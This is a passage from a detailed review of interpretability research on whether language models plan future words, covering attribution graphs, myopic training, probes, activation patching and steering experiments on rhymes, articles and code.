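The replacement model makes substantial errors. Haiku's transcoder has a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%, and the error terms added to correct for it have no interpretation. Ameisen and colleagues tested a replacement without error terms for a small 18-layer model. It chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts, although the test left out the easiest ones. Small differences between a replacement and its original also grow considerably from layer to layer.

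A replacement may produce the right output through different steps than the original model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose computation is known. The transcoder turned a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step effects, which the usual penalty for having many active features favored. Ameisen and colleagues give a similar example themselves. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then asks about Copenhagen, a simpler type of transcoder showed a path through seven "Copenhagen" features, but the cross-layer type reduced this path to features in the first layer.

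The main defense is that Lindsey and colleagues intervened in Haiku itself. They regard effects on the actual output as their most important evidence, because the way they apply the changes guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features. The steps in the graph, from sound to candidates to final word, could therefore be partly wrong, and it would still be true that changing "rabbit" at the line break changes the line.

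However, the interventions were very strong. To suppress a feature, the researchers often set it to minus 10 times its normal activity, although features are never negative in ordinary use. Changes this large might force a word into the text without revealing much about how the model normally works. In the best control for this, Lindsey and colleagues applied the same kind of change, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding "green", at one token after another. It made "green" more likely at the end of the line only when they applied it at the line break. If the strength of the change explained the result, it should have worked at other tokens too, especially just before the last word.

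### Attention that the graph takes as given

Attribution graphs trace the information that moves between positions, but they don't explain why the attention heads moved it. In the couplet, the graph links "rabbit" at the line break to the end of the next line. It doesn't show why heads at "starving" read from the line break instead of, say, from "carrot". This is a serious omission for a claim about planning, because the stored word is useful only if later positions retrieve it at the right time.

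The tests share this limitation. Ameisen and colleagues say their perturbation experiments keep the attention weights from the unchanged run, so they miss any effect a feature has by redirecting attention. Lindsey and colleagues admit that such effects matter. When Haiku gives the opposite of "small", the features for opposites seem to work partly by changing where heads attend, which the graph can't represent. They call this a kind of counterexample to their method.

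Ameisen and colleagues propose studying the query and key weights directly, as Elhage and colleagues did in small models. Queries and keys depend on the features at their positions, so researchers could split an attention score into contributions from pairs of features. For the couplet, they could check whether a high score comes from pairing a feature for "approaching the end of a rhyming line" with the stored "rabbit" feature or with a feature that marks any line break.

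### A word at the end of the line

The best-supported version of the planning view is that a model can represent a few candidate words one line ahead and use them to choose the words in between. In the couplet, that is seven words ahead.

Lindsey and colleagues see it as a sign of planning that Haiku has several alternatives available and writes differently when the researchers favor one over another. This falls short of the search LeCun has in mind, because the graph doesn't show Haiku working out a line for each candidate and comparing the results.

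The experiments also don't show an outline of a whole poem, let alone a whole reply. A message of condolence doesn't need a particular sound at a fixed place, the way rhyming verse does.

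## Is information about later words a plan or a by-product?

In the couplet about the carrot, Lindsey and colleagues found a representation of "rabbit" in the hidden states a line before the model wrote the word. When they altered that representation, the model wrote a different line. Most other studies have found such information without altering it. They show that a researcher can predict later words from present hidden states, but not why the information is there.

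In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine offered two explanations for why a model holds information about later words. Under pre-caching, the model computes something at the present position because it will help later, even if it is useless for the next token. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and the same information happens to be useful at later positions. In the reply to the bereaved owner, for instance, the information that a dog has died makes "so" likely after "I'm" and helps again with "sorry" and "loss".

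### How training could reward preparation

Each prediction in pre-training has its own loss, so it may seem that nothing rewards preparation. But later positions read from earlier ones through attention. If the model gives "loss" a low probability after "sorry for your", the training procedure traces the error back through the attention heads to the hidden states they read from. It then adjusts the weights so that those earlier states would have been more useful. To separate this effect from ordinary learning, Wu and colleagues treat the weights as if each position had its own copy:

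$$\nabla_{\theta}\,\ell=\sum_{i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i+\sum_{i<j}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the copy of the weights at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ is the loss on the prediction at position $j$. The gradient $\nabla$ gives how a loss would change with each weight, and training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The terms with a single index improve each position's own prediction. The terms with $i<j$ train the computation at position $i$ to help with the later prediction at position $j$.

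Wu and colleagues trained some models without the $i<j$ terms and called them myopic. A myopic model can still read from earlier positions and learn what to copy from them, but an error on a later token never changes what it computes at an earlier one. Anything useful it leaves for later is therefore a breadcrumb. The myopia gap, which is the difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, measures how much preparation helps.

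### What models lose without the signal

Wu and colleagues first tried this on a task that almost requires preparation. At every position, a two-layer model receives a random number and a marker. Depending on the marker, the model must either repeat the number or calculate a sine from each of the previous ten numbers and add the results. The sum is easy if the model calculates each sine when the number arrives, although that sine doesn't affect the answer at that position. Calculating all ten sines at once is much harder for such a small network.

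They then trained networks the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on English text. The table shows the losses, which are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Ordinary | Myopic | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sines needed at 1% of positions | 0.096 | 1.10 | 1.26 (always answering zero) |
| Sines needed at every position | 0.0074 | 1.26 | 1.26 (always answering zero) |
| English text | 3.28 | 3.40 | 5.33 (no access to earlier positions) |

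On the sine task, the myopic models did little or no better than a model that always answers zero. The ordinary models learned to calculate sines in advance, even when the sum came up at only 1% of positions and any particular sine had a 90% chance of never being needed. A linear probe could recover the sine of the current number after the first layer. Since a linear formula can't calculate a sine, the model must have calculated it.

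English text gave a very different result. The gap of 0.12 in loss means that the ordinary model gave the right token about 13% more probability on average than the myopic model did. The myopic model still gained about 94% of what the ordinary model gained from access to earlier positions. Wu and colleagues also trained a model to focus on predicting the next token, using the ordinary model's hidden states from earlier positions. Its loss was 3.26, so the ordinary model gives up very little accuracy on the next token to help predict later ones. They concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in a model of this size.

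This is good evidence about typical words, but an average can obscure rare cases. If preparation helped with only one token in twenty, an average gap of 0.12 would mean that it made the right token about eleven times as probable in those cases. Rhymes could be among them. The training texts were also only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for a plan that spans several sentences.

Pre-caching seems to increase with model size. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap grew with size from 70 million upwards. They describe pre-caching as no longer negligible at 2.8 billion. But these models started from weights that ordinary training had produced, so switching methods partway may have caused part of the gap. The models are also small compared with current assistants, and the trend may not continue at the same rate.

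Pre-caching is not necessarily planning. The stored sines are of numbers the model has already received, not of anything it is about to write. The breadcrumbs hypothesis is also compatible with a plan as Hanna and Ameisen define it, which has to shape the words leading up to the planned one. If a representation of "rabbit" makes "like" more probable as the next word, it helps with the present prediction, so even myopic training could produce it. A small myopia gap is therefore evidence against preparation for later words that takes computation away from predicting the next one, but not against every kind of plan.

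### How far ahead researchers can read

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, asked how much of the coming text a single hidden state contains. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They copied the hidden state at "in" into the same layer while the model processed an unrelated prompt. If the model then wrote "New York City", the state must have contained information about those words. Fixed prompts of ordinary words worked poorly, so they also trained an artificial prompt to draw out as much information as possible.

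With the trained prompt, the method predicted the token after the next one with up to about 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a table of common word pairs. The best results came from hidden states in the middle layers, whereas information about the next token was clearest in the last layer.

The new prompt also contained the tokens written in between, so the transplanted state didn't have to supply everything. For example, "New" was already visible when the method had to predict "York". Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favors predictable text. Accuracy was 26% where GPT-J gave its next token a probability below 30%, and 95% where that probability was above 90%. Breadcrumbs would produce this pattern, since a model is most confident in the middle of a set phrase, and recognizing the phrase reveals several words at once.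 The effect wasn't limited to names, since accuracy on names of several tokens was slightly lower, at 44%. Ma and Rui report that the signal in ordinary text fades to baseline about eight tokens ahead, so this type of reading can cover a phrase but not a whole paragraph.

Whole paragraphs are harder to predict word for word, but their subject may be readable. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) took the hidden states of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at the break before a new paragraph, copied them into an otherwise blank prompt, and let the model continue. They also trained a linear map from the hidden states to a numerical summary of the next paragraph, which a separate program turned back into text.

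They compared the results with the real paragraph on a similarity scale where identical meaning would score 1. A blank prompt scored 0.20, the copied states 0.43 and the linear map 0.55. Showing the model the first five tokens of the real paragraph scored 0.50, so the hidden states were roughly as useful as five tokens of text. The linear map got the general subject area right in 76% of cases but recovered a moderate amount of detail in only 3%. A similar attempt to read an outline of the whole reply from the end of the prompt got the subject at least moderately right in 54% of cases and recovered even minimal detail in only 24%.

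The timing of this information suggests that the model doesn't prepare its paragraphs long in advance. Pochinkov and colleagues had Google's Gemma 2 9B write pairs of paragraphs on different topics, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture, and decoded the hidden states at each token around the break between them. Over 20 pairs, similarity to the second topic averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The break is also the first position where the second topic matters for predicting the next token. The information therefore becomes readable when it is needed to predict the next word, as the breadcrumbs hypothesis predicts, and Pochinkov and colleagues call the model relatively myopic.

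### Reading a whole reply from the prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, make the most ambitious claim of this kind. They trained probes on hidden states from the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict six properties of the reply:

- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
- which animal would appear in a story
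- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a difficult question would be correct
- whether it would rightly accept or reject a factual claim

They tested four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, along with versions that had only been pre-trained. The probes were small networks with one hidden layer. For the chat models, the predicted length and number of steps correlated strongly with the real values, and predictions of the other four properties were all better than random guessing. Probes trained on one set of maths problems also worked on another, though less accurately, so they probably had not just memorized quirks of one dataset.

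Several of these properties may depend mostly on the prompt. A question about why oceans matter usually gets a long answer, a complicated maths problem usually needs more steps than a simple one, and a model may be likely to get a question wrong simply because it is hard. A probe can learn to recognize such prompts without detecting any decision about the reply. For the four classification tasks, Dong and colleagues used random guessing as the baseline. A stricter baseline would be a separate program that makes the same predictions from the text of the prompt alone. If a probe did no better than that program, its accuracy would not be evidence about the model's intentions.

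When Dong and colleagues asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers, the estimates were far worse than the probes' predictions. For models without post-training, the correlation with the actual length was close to zero. This is hard to explain if the models have a plan that they can freely access. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models contain more planning information than they can report. It's also possible that the probes learned how length relates to the prompt, and that the models never compute a length at all.

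Dong and colleagues also tracked two of the properties, the choice of animal and the correctness of the answer, through the reply. The probes were accurate at the start, less accurate in the middle and more accurate near the end. They interpret this as an initial overall plan followed by a phase of local word choice. But they reused probes they had already trained, so the dip could just mean the model stores the same information in a different form once it is writing.

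### Predictable text without a plan

Dong and colleagues and Pochinkov and colleagues both treat successfully reading information about later words as planning by definition. Hanna and Ameisen reject this loose use of the word with their example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. To write 8 after 6, the model needs the current number and the rule "add 2". A probe that finds both can also predict 10, 12 and 14, although the model has computed nothing beyond 8.

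Hanna and Ameisen also repeat the warning that probes can find information the model never uses. For example, if a hidden state reflects that a story is set in a park, a probe can use that to predict the word "squirrel", even if the model doesn't select the animal until it has to write the word.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues) tries to avoid the problems of probes by measuring how much information two groups of hidden states share. An auxiliary network compresses each group into one of a limited number of codes. The researchers then count how often each pair of codes occurs together and calculate the mutual information:

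$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The shared information is zero if the codes are independent. If each side has two equally common codes and they always occur in the same pairs, it is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The researchers can compare the states before a reply with the states at later tokens to see how far ahead the shared information extends.

They found that this distance depends on the task. In text that follows local grammatical rules, the states before the output mostly shared information with the next token or so. When a task required looking further ahead, they also shared information with later tokens. If a problem had several correct continuations, the model's states also retained information about the ones it didn't write. Retaining that information still isn't search in LeCun's sense, which requires comparing the options.

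Mutual information can be high without a plan, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't treat it as a direct measure of planning. Suppose half of a model's users write about a death and half about the weather, and only those who mention a death get gentle replies. The codes for the messages and the codes for the replies would then share the full 0.69 nats, whether the model had planned to be gentle or had worked out each word from the message in turn. Their method avoids the concern that a probe, rather than the model, computed the information, but it can't distinguish a plan from a common cause such as the user's message.

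### Moving the animal to another story

Hanna and Ameisen ran a causal test of one of Dong and colleagues' six results. They took the first sentences of 1,000 short children's stories and asked models to add a sentence that introduced a new animal. They kept the cases with the four most common animals, usually more than 600, and trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict which animal would appear. The original result held for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, one of the models Dong and colleagues had used, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly every layer. (F1 runs from 0 to 1, and guessing among four equally common animals would give about 0.25.) Two Qwen-3 models came close to 0.6, but the result was much weaker in the other models, which stayed below 0.5.

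The researchers then paired each story with one that had led to a different animal. While the model continued the first story, they replaced its hidden states in every layer at once, at the last token of the prompt, with those from the second story. If the information the probe had found determined the animal, the second story's animal should now appear in the first.

It appeared in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested. The animal changed at all in fewer than 30%. Llama 3 responded more than the other models, but its output still usually kept the original animal.

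The test has a weakness that Hanna and Ameisen partly acknowledge. They replaced the hidden states at only one position, so later attention heads could still read from the rest of the first story. If the model had stored its choice of animal at several positions, changing one of them might not have changed which animal it wrote. The model may therefore still have had a plan, but the result shows that a probe can read an animal from a position that has little influence on which animal the model writes.

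Another reason for doubt is that in one continuation, which mentions "a small, curious fox", the words before "fox" could describe many animals. Even if the model had chosen the fox early, there is no sign that the choice shaped the sentence the way "rabbit" did in the couplet.

Hanna and Ameisen tested only the animal task. The early information about a reply's length or the answer to a multiple-choice question could still influence the text. This is plausible for the answer, since a model can often work it out from the question and then write an explanation that leads to it. Researchers would have to intervene on the early information to find out.

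### Whether a gentle reply is planned

Condolences are especially likely to produce misleading signs of planning. Nearly every reply from a chat assistant to "My dog died this morning" will be gentle, so a probe that only detects the death can predict the tone almost perfectly. Sofroniew and colleagues found information about sadness just before the reply to a similar message, but that information also helps the model choose the first word.

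To separate a plan from a by-product, a researcher would have to keep the message the same and change only what the model represents about the later text. Gentleness itself is a poor target, because it affects every word from the first onwards. A better one is something specific that comes late, such as a closing question about the dog. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Collect replies to many messages about dead pets, some ending in a question about the animal and others in practical advice. Look for a direction in the hidden states before the reply that distinguishes them.
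2. Remove that direction at the end of a message that normally leads to the question, and let the model write the reply.
3. Repeat this with the reply's first sentence held fixed, so that the change can't work just by altering the opening words.
4. Make the same change at other tokens and with random directions, to check that any effect isn't general disruption.

The message still mentions the dog and its death, so everything that made the reply predictable remains. If the model still ends with the question, the information at that position was probably a by-product, or the model had a copy elsewhere. If the question disappears even when the earlier words are the same, the representation helped cause the question. That result would meet Hanna and Ameisen's condition for forward planning. For backward planning, the sentences before the question would also have to change, for example by no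 longer mentioning the years the owner and the dog had spent together.

Copying the whole hidden state from one message to another, as in the animal test, would be less informative here because the copied state would contain facts about the other owner's dog along with any plan. Those facts alone might lead the model to generate a question about that dog.

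## Does the model act on what it anticipates?

Changing the "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku changed the line it wrote, which is evidence that the model uses what it anticipates. Other researchers have since run similar tests on open models, and their conclusions range from universal planning to hardly any.

### Choosing "a" or "an" before the noun

A plan can be as short as one word. A reply to the bereaved owner might contain "Losing a dog" or "Losing an animal", and the model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes the noun that determines which is correct. Hanna and Ameisen tested this choice in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using descriptions of 108 professions and 350 other nouns. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant".

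Every model wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, but "a" is much more common than "an", and the two smallest models never chose "an". Only the 14-billion-parameter model also got "an" right more than 80% of the time.

A related test shows that smaller models can work out a later word without using it to choose the verb before it. The prompt "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" should continue with "is 1". Even the smallest models produced the right number when the researchers supplied the verb. But when the answer was one, models with fewer than 8 billion parameters mostly chose "are", which led to sentences like "there are 1 dog".

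In the 14-billion-parameter model, features that represent "accountant" are already active at the word "is", and they activate further features that promote "an". When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the coming noun's features, the probability of "an" fell, but the same change had almost no effect in sentences that called for "a". They also multiplied the noun's features by five in sentences where a model had failed to write "an". This made "an" much more probable, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, while multiplying random features did not have this effect.

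A feature for "accountant" seems to promote "an" mostly through other features, rather than by raising its logit directly because the two words often occur together. When Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features so that only the direct effect remained, most of the improvement disappeared. The model also seems to be doing more than treating "an accountant" as one long word, since features for "1" make it write "is" in "there is 1 dog left", and "is 1" is not a set phrase.

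The ability varies across languages. In Spanish, where "el" or "la" depends on the gender of the noun, no model got more than about 60% of the "la" cases right, and the models had few features for the coming noun. In Chinese, a measure word goes between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Changing the features for the coming noun changed the measure word in up to 52% of cases, though this test used only ten sentences.

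In *What's the plan?*, Jim Maar and colleagues found effects on "a" and "an" much more widely. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on questions with paired answers, such as "an eye" and "a heart". At the end of a question about an eye, they added a vector that moved the model towards "heart". This made "a" more common and "an" less common in all 23 models. The result is compatible with the failures of the small Qwen-3 models, because a model that usually gets "an" wrong can still write it slightly more often when the coming noun starts with a vowel.

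Maar and colleagues also checked whether such a vector changes the coming answer or only the word before it. They told Gemma 3 27B that there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, and had it complete an answer beginning "Now there". It normally continued with "are 3". With a vector for the answer "1", it wrote "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When the researchers typed "is" into the answer instead of using the vector, the model never wrote "1", so the vector must have changed the number as well as the verb. But this was a favorable example. Across all test questions with the answer "3", the vector produced "is" in 9.4% of cases and "1" in 9.0%. In the opposite direction, from "1" to "3", the vector produced "are" in 52.8% of cases but never "3", so it probably changed only the verb.

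### Changing the rhyme from the end of the first line

A rhyme at the end of a line leaves room for a longer plan than an article, which comes just before its noun. Maar and colleagues chose ten rhyme families, groups of rhyming words such as "king" and "ring". Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 opening lines for each family. The researchers used 85 to calculate steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. For each pair of families, they subtracted one family's average hidden state from the other's, as Tigges and colleagues had done for sentiment, and multiplied the difference by 1.5.

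They added this vector in one layer, at a single position near the end of the first line, and let the model write the second line. They took 50 samples per opening line. For example, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With a vector for words like "night" added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

All but two models, which rhymed badly anyway, rhymed with the new rhyme family about as often as they normally rhymed with the original one. In every model the vector worked at the last word of the first line, but it had a strong effect at the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

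The position matters because the hidden state at "wing" encodes the word's sound whether or not the model plans. If researchers change that sound, any later position that attends to the word will get the new one, so steering there is much like editing the first line. Even a model that improvised the line and selected a rhyme only at the end would respond to the vector. A line break has no sound of its own, so any information about the rhyme there must have come from earlier words.

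*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) focuses on this difference, testing 14 models from the Qwen-3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families with up to 70 billion parameters. Ma and Rui first trained probes to predict the last word of a couplet's second line from the hidden state at the line break, about eight tokens earlier. These probes were far more accurate than control probes on ordinary text, which did no better at that distance than guessing from word frequencies. This suggests that hidden states don't routinely contain such information.

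The signal at the line break grew with model size. In Gemma 3, probes at the line break were 11 percentage points more accurate than probes at the next token in the smallest model, and 38 points more accurate in the largest. In Qwen-3 and Llama 3, the difference was indistinguishable from zero in models with up to 8 billion parameters but clear in the largest ones.

To see whether the models used the information, Ma and Rui took pairs of opening lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They ran the model on the line with "fright", replaced the hidden state at one position with the state from the line with "fear", and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". The table shows the results for four models when Ma and Rui replaced the states in every layer at once.

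| Model | Rhyme switched by a change at the last word | Rhyme switched by a change at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

In both Qwen-3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, probes could decode the rhyme from the model's state at the line break, but changing that state almost never changed the rhyme. Ma and Rui suggest that the state may contain the rhyme because the line break attends to the last word, without anything later using that information. The probe results therefore don't show that these models plan the rhyme.

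In Gemma 3 27B, the influence moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30, a shift called a handoff. Changing the model's state at the last word works best before that layer, while changing it at the line break works best afterward. Changing the line-break state in layer 33 alone redirected 63% of the rhymes. This estimate is rough, because the test used only five pairs of lines and the rate varied from 40% to 90% between pairs. But steering vectors calculated from a thousand opening lines gave the same contrast between Gemma 3 27B and the other two large models. Replacing the state at the last word with zeros, or with one from an unrelated sentence about the weather, produced almost no rhymes with the other word, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the switch.

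### The heads that carry the rhyme

Information about the rhyme can reach the line break only through attention heads. Ma and Rui looked for these heads in Gemma 3 27B by replacing the output of one head at a time, but no single head had a measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how strongly each attended from the line break to the last word. Three heads put at least 95% of their attention on that word. Replacing these three together had almost no effect, but replacing the top five switched 46% of the rhymes.

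In a stricter version, they changed only the last word, recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break, and inserted only those outputs into an otherwise normal run. This switched 57% of the rhymes, compared with 63% when they replaced the whole hidden state. Doing the same with random sets of heads, or with MLPs, had no effect. Ma and Rui don't explain why changing three heads has no effect while changing five has such a large one. Perhaps the unchanged heads supply enough information about the original rhyme to preserve it until most of the group has changed. A search that tested heads only one at a time would have missed all five.

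These heads copy the rhyme to the line break, and other heads have to retrieve it when it is needed. Maar and colleagues found two such heads in Gemma 2 9B, in layers 30 and 31. After a first line ending in "brick" and the words "And stood for years, enduring", the model ranked "every trick" above "sun and rain". Steering the model with a vector for words like "rain" reversed the order. The researchers then ran the model without steering but replaced the two heads' outputs with those from the steered run. The logit of the first token of "sun and rain" minus that of "every trick" was −2.6 without steering, 5.48 with steering and 4.61 with only the two heads changed. By the same calculation that Tang and colleagues used for their cake prompts, the two heads recovered 7.21/8.08 of the effect, or 89%. In three other couplets, they recovered 59%, 66% and 93%. Four couplets are a small sample,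 but two heads out of hundreds would rarely have such an effect by chance.

Both heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they make a significant difference only at certain points in the second line, usually near its end. MLPs in the following layers then turn the sound into particular words. The same heads contributed little when the model chose between answers like "eye" and "heart", and a different head was important there. These results show no sign of a single head that plans for every task.

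Hanna and Ameisen traced a similar late retrieval in Qwen-3. In the larger models, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" become active partway through the second line. They make attention heads attend to the end of the first line and bring over its sound. When Hanna and Ameisen amplified these features early in the line, most models produced a rhyme more than two words too soon. When they suppressed the features in couplets the models had rhymed correctly, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time. These tests help explain when the heads retrieve the rhyme sound and from where, which the attribution graphs of Haiku leave open.

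### Whether the words before the rhyme prepare for it

A model that retrieves a sound just before the last word is rhyming without backward planning. Maar and colleagues devised a simple test of whether the earlier words prepare for the rhyme:

1. The model writes the second line of a couplet, for example "And stood for years, enduring every trick".
2. The researchers delete the first line and the last word, leaving "And stood for years, enduring every".
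3. The model completes this fragment, and they count how often the new word belongs to the original rhyme family.

The fragment doesn't show that its line had to rhyme with "brick", so if the model still tends to write words like "trick", the line itself must lead there. All 23 models continued the fragments with words from the original rhyme family more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often words from the other families appeared. Lines written under steering led to the new family at nearly the same rate. The vector had therefore changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

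The test doesn't show how far ahead the preparation starts, because the researchers removed only the last word. A model that retrieved the sound three words before the end and wrote "in a golden" to introduce "light" would still pass the test. The vector may also carry some meaning along with the sound. "Light", "night" and "bright" are related in meaning, so a vector calculated from them could make the whole line more about light. Still, the influence sometimes starts early. In one line by Gemma 3 27B, steering had already changed the model's most likely next word after the opening word, "Now".

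Hanna and Ameisen used a different test and reached a more negative conclusion. At the end of a couplet's first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme sound and amplified those for another couplet's. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the larger model normally rhymed correctly in about 60% of couplets. The words in the middle of the second line also changed more than random sampling would explain.

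But steering can change the words of a line without making them lead better to the new rhyme. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen took the line the model had written normally and the line it had written under steering, removed the last word from each, and had the model finish both with the steering still on. If the steered words had set up the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after them. It produced the rhyme about equally often in both lines, so the steered words were apparently no better suited to the new ending than the original ones.

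The researchers did find hints of planning over short phrases. In a small minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model had a feature for a particular word, such as "night", before it wrote "in the night". They then amplified such features in the middle of simple children's stories. Sometimes the model adapted the words before the target, as when it wrote "had a recurring dream" with the feature for "dream" amplified. Even in the largest model, only about 10% of the outputs were coherent, contained the target word and had wording adapted to it.

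### Planning and improvising in computer code

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in the small model Gemma 2 2B. They say a model plans for a later token if it has a feature that promotes that token, and if subtracting the feature at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the text. If the feature matters only immediately before the token, they count the model as improvising.

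Given the line about the carrot that had revealed planning in Haiku, the model continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both conditions. Features for "habit" influenced the text only at the last word, where the sound of "grab it" and the sense of compulsion in "had to" apparently combined to select it. A model can therefore write a good rhyme without planning it.

Of 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve, 13 were classified as planning and 11 as improvisation. The other 36 didn't clearly fit either label. In some, the later token was already in the prompt, and in others the intervention turned the output into nonsense.

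In one planning case, the model had to write a program that sorts pairs of items by the second item in each pair. The correct program names the list, adds a comma and then gives a sorting rule containing the number 1, which refers to the second item because programmers count from 0. When the researchers suppressed features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed. The model needs the comma before it can write the "1", much as it needs "an" before "accountant".

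The evidence for some of these plans is weaker than the strict definition suggests. In the sorting task, the earliest feature that counted as planning was in the model's first layer. In another task, Nainani and colleagues traced a plan for the "2" in a formula back to the first layer at the word "find" in the instructions. It seems unlikely that a model could have worked out a formula after one layer. They also acknowledge that some features that pass their test probably represent several unrelated things, so subtracting one may disturb something other than a plan.

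They also compared this model with the version that had only been pre-trained. That version solved all 11 improvisation tasks but just 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On the formula task, it had features for the correct "2" but also for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features produced the right answer. Nainani and colleagues conclude that post-training improves the choice between plans but doesn't create the ability to plan. That fits the results of Maar and colleagues, whose models generally rhymed better and scored higher on the planning measures after post-training.

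### Why the verdicts differ

The table compares what happened when the researchers changed information about a later word.

| Study | Models | Did the later word change? | Did the words before it prepare for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Yes, in all models | Yes, at least slightly in all models |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion | New rhyme in about 40% of couplets in the larger models | Hardly in couplets; reliably for "an" only at 14 billion |
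| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion | In most models after a change at the last word; only in Gemma 3 27B after a change at the line break | Not tested |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | In 13 of 60 coding tasks; not in the couplet | In the same 13 tasks |

Part of the disagreement is about what to count as planning. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal, and they count steering at the last word of the first line as evidence of it. Ma and Rui describe the same behavior as reading the rhyme back from the first line, and reserve the term "planning site" for a position whose stored information demonstrably redirects the rhyme. They look for such a site at the line break. The measurements themselves largely agree. In both studies, changes at the last word work in most models, while changes at the line break work in Gemma 3 27B but hardly at all in Qwen-3 or Llama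 3. (Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma 2 9B, the other model in which Maar and colleagues found a strong effect there.)

Ma and Rui's standard helps separate a stored rhyme from the word that supplied it, but a model could plan without meeting that standard. As it starts the second line, the model could read "wing" and choose every word to lead to "sing", without storing anything at the line break. Ma and Rui would have missed this, because they counted only the final rhymes and their prompts already contained the first few words of the second line. Their negative results for Qwen-3 and Llama 3 are strong evidence against storage at the line break, but not against planning in general.

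Gemma 3 27B seems to use both routes. When Maar and colleagues blocked all attention to the line break, the model still rhymed well because later positions could read the last word directly. It also rhymed well when they blocked attention only to the last word, but failed when they blocked both.

The conflict over backward planning is harder to resolve, because both Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Maar and colleagues' test is more sensitive because it removes every other clue to the rhyme, so even a slight tendency in the line can show up. Hanna and Ameisen leave the steering on, so the line has to add something to a signal that already favors the new rhyme, and a slight tendency could disappear. They also say their method missed many rhyme features, so they probably changed only part of the model's information about the rhyme.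 But Maar and colleagues used the layer and position where steering worked best in each model, so their results show the effect under favorable conditions. Most likely, these models do prepare for a rhyme, but weakly and mostly near the end of the line.

Model size explains some of the differences. Hanna and Ameisen found that the ability to anticipate a word develops before the ability to prepare for it. They suggest that backward planning is hard to learn because a model must prepare differently for each kind of word. Teacher forcing may also reduce the pressure to learn it. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output could increase that pressure, because the model then has to continue from its own mistakes.

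Size can't be the whole explanation. Llama 3.1 70B is more than twice as large as Gemma 3 27B but doesn't use the rhyme at the line break. Gemma also treats the comma and the line break as separate tokens, while Qwen-3 and Llama 3 combine them. But the smaller Gemma 3 models also keep them separate, and they show no handoff. Ma and Rui do not identify a cause.

### Experiments that could settle the question

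A better test would change the word the model is heading for without changing the rhyme sound. If the first line ends in "tight", the second could end in either "night" or "light". Looking up the sound at the end of the line would not lead a model to favor one of them early. If a change at the line break turned "night" into "light" and the words before it changed to suit, looking up the rhyme could not explain the result.

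Maar and colleagues tried part of this with a single opening line. Their vectors changed how often the model's next line ended in the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. They suspect that planning for a specific word emerges in larger models. They report only the last words, so the result doesn't show whether the rest of the line adapted. The experiment needs hundreds of opening lines and a count of how often "light" fits the new line better than the old one.

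To help distinguish a plan from a late lookup, researchers could block attention to the first line while the model writes the first half of the second, then restore it. This would have no effect if the model retrieves the rhyme near the end, but if it plans from the start, the first half would lead less naturally to the rhyme. The completion test could measure the same thing if researchers deleted the last three or four words instead of one.

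Running both tests of backward planning on the same Qwen-3 couplets would show whether the conflict comes from the methods. Repeating them on newer models would also help, since the most recent ones in these studies, Qwen-3 and Gemma 3, date from 2025. For most leading commercial assistants, the developers would have to run the tests themselves or give researchers access.

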